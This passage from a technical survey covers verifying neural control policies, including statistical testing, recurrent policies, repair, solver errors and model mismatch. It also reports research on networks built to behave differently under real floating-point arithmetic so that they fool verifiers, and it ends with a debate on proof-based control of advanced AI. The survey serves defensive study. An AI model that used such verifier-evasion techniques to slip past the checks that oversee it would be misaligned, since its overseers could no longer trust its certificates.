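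Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used this kind of test on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. They required 99 per cent confidence that the policy violates its safety limits or misses a performance target in at most 1 per cent of runs, which takes 459 runs in a row without either failure. Whenever a policy failed, they added the failed runs to its training set and restarted the test on the new version. Once it passed, they enlarged the region of starting states and repeated the process.

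The final region had 224 times the volume of one that they had certified mathematically for a simple linear controller. In 12 dimensions, that makes it only about 57 per cent wider along each axis on average. For a pole on a cart, with four variables, the region grew by a factor of 6.1, which is also about 57 per cent per axis.

Four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning methods all failed the test, breaking a safety limit in 5 to 48 per cent of runs on the original quadrotor region, although their training curves had levelled off at similar rewards. A test of a few hundred runs is worth doing before attempting a proof.

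A policy that passed could still fail every time from a small group of starting states, because the test draws starting states at random. The 99 per cent confidence also applies to each test separately. If training produced 20 policies in a row that each fail slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one passes would be about 18 per cent.

### The methods side by side

These cases are among the larger ones for each method:

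| Method | State variables | Horizon | What it establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval abstraction (Bacci and Parker, pendulum) | 2 | 6 steps | Upper bound on failure from every start | 71 minutes |
| Certificate with a neural controller (Kong and colleagues) | 3 | none | Success at least 0.95 from every start | 23 hours |
| Certificate for a linear-drift process (Kong and colleagues) | 5 | none | Success at least 0.95 from every start | 32 hours |
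| Certificate fitted to samples (Kong and colleagues) | 10 | none | A bound that depends on unchecked states | 94 seconds |
| Statistical test (Curcio and colleagues) | 12 | fixed | Violations in at most 1% of random starts, with 99% confidence | 459 clean runs |

Only the two sampling-based methods handle more than five variables. Among the methods that prove something about every starting state, certificates handle one or two more variables than grids. Their clearer advantage is in run length, because a certificate covers runs of any length without extra computation, while Bacci and Parker's abstraction grows with every step.

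Scaling with network size follows a different pattern. A statistical test only has to run the network, so it could in principle handle a policy with billions of parameters. But a certificate needs bounds on the network's behaviour throughout every cell, and an interval abstraction needs them throughout every region.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, and its decision depends on both this list and the current observation. The verifier's description of the system therefore has to include the hidden state. With 64 hidden numbers, a grid that splits each number's range into only two intervals has $2^{64}$ cells, which is too many to enumerate.

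Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, compute bounds on the hidden state and the environment together, step by step. They give a small example of how badly this can go. A network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and updates its memory $z$ by

$$z_t = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

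Bounding each part separately raises the upper bound on $z$ by 1 at every step, to 3 after three steps. In fact, the first term is never larger than the second, and $z$ is always 0. Mixed-integer programming gives this exact result because it accounts for how the terms depend on each other. Hosseini and colleagues first use the bounds that need less computation to settle as many ReLU units as possible, then run the exact method on the rest. This was up to ten times faster than earlier work.

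An algorithm can always solve their problem when there is a horizon. Without one, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. They can still settle some cases, for example by finding a region that the system never leaves. The environment in their models can behave in several ways but has no probabilities, so the result is only whether a failure is possible.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate the share of a policy's feasible hidden states (its memory) that lead to an undesired action for a given observation. Many hidden states can never occur in a real run, and a verifier that includes them may raise false alarms. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, therefore trains a classifier on hidden states from the policy's own runs to recognise feasible ones, then samples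 feasible states to make the estimate.

They treat this share as the probability of undesired behaviour, but the two can differ a lot. If 1 per cent of the feasible memory is dangerous and the robot's memory is in that part half the time, the robot makes the bad decision half the time. The estimate also depends on the classifier and covers only one decision, so it can't replace an analysis of whole runs. Marzari and colleagues explain that transformers are harder still, because they attend to histories of varying length and their attention mechanism doesn't fit the piecewise-linear methods that work for ReLU networks.

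### Repairing a policy that fails

A failed proof can at least show where the policy needs to change. Blocking the last action before a crash is often too late, as with the speeding car, and retraining the whole network can introduce new failures. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed reachability analysis to make small changes earlier in the run. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one action in each:

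1. Follow the reachable regions forward until one of them might become unsafe.
2. Search for other actions that would keep the system safe from there.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search again, looking one step further ahead.
4. Choose one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, and resume the analysis.

If the method returns a repaired controller, it also returns the proof. It can also stop without a result, which doesn't mean that the controller is unsafe or beyond repair.

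On a cruise-control task with two state variables, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved that they never hit the car ahead over any number of steps. Remembering which regions were already lost cut the average time on a smaller version of the task from 163 seconds to 29. Retraining with a safety objective took longer, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every simulated run.

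In another task, a controller for a car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and completed the proof in 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether the original violation was real. It may have been a rare failure, since 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Alternatively, the analysis may have overestimated the reachable regions.

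For a spacecraft-docking task, repairing the least safe controller changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. The controller must therefore have more than 330 million cells, over a hundred times the number of states in COOL-MC's largest chain. ReachECO can handle so many because it examines only the cells that its reachable regions touch. But those regions grow quickly with the number of state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

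## What can still go wrong after the proof succeeds?

A controller with a proof can still crash. Earlier sections covered errors from merging unlike states and from estimating a learned model with too little data. Other errors come from outside the abstraction. The solver may compute the wrong number, the network may run differently on the robot than in the proof, or the model may not match the warehouse.

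### A solver that stops too early

For a requirement with a horizon of $k$ steps, $k$ passes of the recursion from the first section give the answer, apart from rounding error. Without a horizon, a model checker can use value iteration, which repeats the same recursion, usually until a pass changes no state's value by more than a tolerance such as $10^{-6}$. PRISM and Storm use variants of value iteration by default, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

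A solver that stops when its computed value changes little between passes can still have a large error. Suppose that at each step a patrolling robot crashes with probability $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and retires safely with probability $1 \times 10^{-7}$. It eventually crashes with probability 0.8. The first pass raises the computed value from 0 to $4 \times 10^{-7}$. That change is within the tolerance, so the solver stops and reports a failure probability of $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

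Milder versions of this error are easier to miss. If runs like these last 10,000 steps on average, a change of $10^{-6}$ in the final iteration leaves an error of about 0.01. Value iteration starts at 0 and approaches the failure probability from below, so the error makes the policy look safer than it is. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) tested PRISM and Storm on a small MDP whose highest probability of reaching a target is 0.75. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248. A tolerance of $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, but neither result came with a bound on its error.

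Interval iteration adds a second calculation that starts at 1 and decreases, and it stops only when the two results are nearly equal. The solver first has to find the states from which failure is impossible, because the second calculation could otherwise stay at 1 there. This would happen with a parked robot, whose new value always equals its old one. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave the right answer but needed about 300,000 passes.

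Their own method usually needs fewer. Let $a_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps from $s$, and $b_k(s)$ the probability that the run is still undecided after $k$ steps. If $t$ ranges over the undecided states and every $b_k(t)$ is below 1, then

$$a_k(s) + b_k(s)\min_t \frac{a_k(t)}{1-b_k(t)} \;\le\; p(s) \;\le\; a_k(s) + b_k(s)\max_t \frac{a_k(t)}{1-b_k(t)}.$$

The upper bound comes from assuming that every undecided run lands in the worst state and tries again from there. For the patrolling robot, one pass gives a ratio of $4 \times 10^{-7} / (5 \times 10^{-7}) = 0.8$, so both bounds are exactly 0.8. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) has a similar example that takes one pass instead of 682. On ordinary benchmarks, the average speedup was only about 20 per cent.

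### Answers that a small program can check

People can still make mistakes when they write down or code a sound algorithm. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects one of 78 benchmark models. An implementation of interval iteration in the model checker mcsta never converges on some inputs. The team used a proof assistant to prove their own implementation correct, including its rounding, and it was about as fast as the leading tools.

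The alternative is to leave the solver unverified and check each answer. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) have Storm return a number $x(s)$ for every state. For an upper bound on a Markov chain's failure probability, $x$ works like the function $V$ from the previous section. It must be 1 in unsafe states and must not rise on average after a step from any other state. A separate program can check this state by state with exact fractions.

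For a lower bound, it isn't enough that $x$ never falls on average, because the parked robot would meet this condition with $x = 1$. The certificate also has to show that an unsafe state is reachable from every state where $x$ is above 0.

Chatterjee and colleagues certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, and the checks exposed bugs in their additions to Storm. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. COOL-MC's largest chain, with almost three million states, falls between these sizes.

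The certificate covers the chain but not the program that built it. For a neural policy, this unverified program reads the PRISM model, queries the network and handles unavailable actions.

### A network that runs differently on the robot

Most tools that analyse a network's weights assume exact arithmetic in their proofs. Real hardware uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ comes out slightly larger than $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

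Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still miss what the deployed network returns. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on networks designed to change their behaviour with the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every configuration failed on at least one network that misbehaved in some real environment. They expect a sound verifier will need many assumptions about the hardware and software that run the network.

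Rounding errors can make a proof false, but ordinary networks appear to be much less fragile than networks built to deceive a verifier. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined proofs that small changes to an image can't change its classification. For three normally trained 32-bit networks, a search found no certified test image whose proof was false at the usual size of change. When an adversary controlled the weights, the search showed that up to 7.9 per cent of the proofs were false. Rounding is therefore a larger concern when the network comes from an untrusted source.

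Murray also built a check that adds an explicit bound on the rounding error. On five of six networks, the share of inputs it could certify fell by at most about 6 percentage points. On the sixth, it fell from 46 to 19 per cent, but measuring the network's behaviour in advance raised it to 33. The check certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic, which is a problem because specialised hardware often uses 16 or even 8 bits.

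Verifying the program code directly would account for rounding, but the tools aren't ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the problems and a wrong one on 3 per cent.

For a deterministic policy, a verifier can guard against rounding by allowing two actions whenever their scores differ by less than the possible rounding error. COOL-MC runs the network itself, so its chain already reflects the robot's rounding, but only if the robot uses the same arithmetic.

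### A model that doesn't match the warehouse

Suppose a robot's crash probability is 0.0001 per step in the model, and the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.05 over 500 steps. The computed failure probability is $1 - 0.9999^{500}$, or about 0.049, so the robot passes. If the true crash probability is 0.0002 per step, the true failure probability is about 0.095. This is almost double the computed value because of an error of 0.0001 in the model, which no check of the solver or the network would reveal.

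An uncertainty set, which is a set of allowed transition probabilities, can account for some of this error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models of this kind, including the interval MDPs from earlier sections. If the robot's crash probability may be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.0002 per step, its failure probability lies between 0.025 and 0.095. The true value is within these bounds, but so is the limit of 0.05, so we can't tell whether the robot meets it. Narrowing the bounds requires data. It takes about 30,000 steps without a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the crash probability is at most 0.0001 per step.

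Volk and colleagues show that even modest uncertainty about a model's probabilities can lead to a wide range of results. With a fair die, the best strategy in the orchard game wins with probability 0.6314. When they let the probability of each face vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best achievable probability of winning ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961.

Some of that width is artificial because the intervals let the die's bias change from state to state, which doesn't happen with a real die. In the worst case, the bias can favour whichever tree is already empty. Requiring the same bias in every state would narrow the range, but it would turn the problem into the much harder one with unknown parameters discussed in the section on verifying systems in parts.

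Uncertainty sets help least when the model leaves out a possible outcome. Some methods assume that the list of possible next states is right and only their probabilities are unknown, which *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the constant-support assumption. If the modeller didn't know that forklifts use a corridor, the model has no transition to a collision there, and widening the intervals on the other transitions won't add one.

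Testing without a written model still has this difficulty, because conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones, as Curcio and colleagues acknowledge. Marzari and colleagues list what a guarantee should cover, such as one environment or a set of them, as an open problem in the field.

### What the camera sees

If a policy acts on images, verifying it over whole runs also requires knowing which images the camera may produce in each state, but nobody can write down a rule for every pixel under every kind of light.

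Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoided this in a 2023 case study, *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. As in their runway example from the section on verifying systems in parts, the aircraft relies on a camera and a network, which here estimates its position and heading. They ran the network on a representative set of labelled images and counted how often each true situation $s$ led to each estimate $\hat s$. These frequencies, $c(\hat s \mid s)$, replace both the camera and the network in the model. If the controller $\pi$ chooses one action for each estimate, the transition probabilities become

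$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_{\hat s} c(\hat s \mid s)\,P(s,\pi(\hat s),s').$$

The result is a small Markov chain that an ordinary probabilistic model checker can analyse, however large the vision network is.

The chain's failure probability applies to the aircraft only if the error rates are right. Confidence intervals can account for the limited number of images, but not for weather or runways that the images don't include.

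The summary also treats errors in successive images as independent once the true situation is known. Suppose a network misreads 5 per cent of images, and three misreadings in a row cause an accident. If the errors are independent, the probability of misreading any three given images is $0.05^3 = 0.000125$. But suppose the errors all occur in low sun, which affects a tenth of trips, and the network misreads half the images on those trips. The probability is then $0.1 \times 0.5^3 = 0.0125$, which is 100 times higher. Adding lighting to the state would fix this particular miscalculation, but only if someone thought of it and labelled the images accordingly.

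### Can guarantees like these cover advanced AI?

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from robots and aircraft to highly capable AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that such proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They proposed having powerful AI write both the software and a proof that the software meets human requirements. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a small, trusted program could do the checking, and people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

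Dalrymple and colleagues generalized the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guarantee needs a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof relative to that model. The methods in this report are small-scale examples, with an MDP as the world model and a PCTL formula as the specification.

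Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Dickson argues that the threats that worry people most involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model in enough detail and whose starting conditions we could not measure precisely enough. At most, we could expect a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time.

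Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to a model, but they disagree about how good the model can be. Suppose a proof limits the failure probability to one in a million if the model is right, and engineers are 95 per cent sure that it is. They can then bound the overall failure probability only at about 5 per cent, and a stronger proof would barely lower that bound. Engineers can become more confident in a model of a taxiing aircraft by testing it against thousands of real runs. But a world model for an AI that advises millions of people would have to predict what those people do next, and no one knows how to build one that could support such a bound.

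Writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the machine-checked theory behind the rounding check. Murray audited the definitions and main theorems, and a proof assistant checked the steps. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's point about untrusted provers, but it doesn't answer Dickson, since a proof assistant can't check whether the definitions describe the world.

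More recent work tries to manage the gap between the model and the world instead of closing it. Under Delgrange's agenda for continuous verification, described earlier, an agent would collect more data or reject risky changes when the safety margin becomes too small. One existing approach, safe policy improvement, accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one in every model consistent with the data. So far it needs a lot of data and works mainly on small problems. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, predicts that progress will come from relaxing some of today's strong guarantees to handle larger systems with fewer assumptions about the environment.

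These proposals answer Dickson best when a model's errors can be detected before they cause harm. For example, a delivery robot can detect forklifts in a corridor and stop relying on its old proof. If the first sign of an error is an accident, monitoring comes too late, and safety depends on the model having been right from the start.
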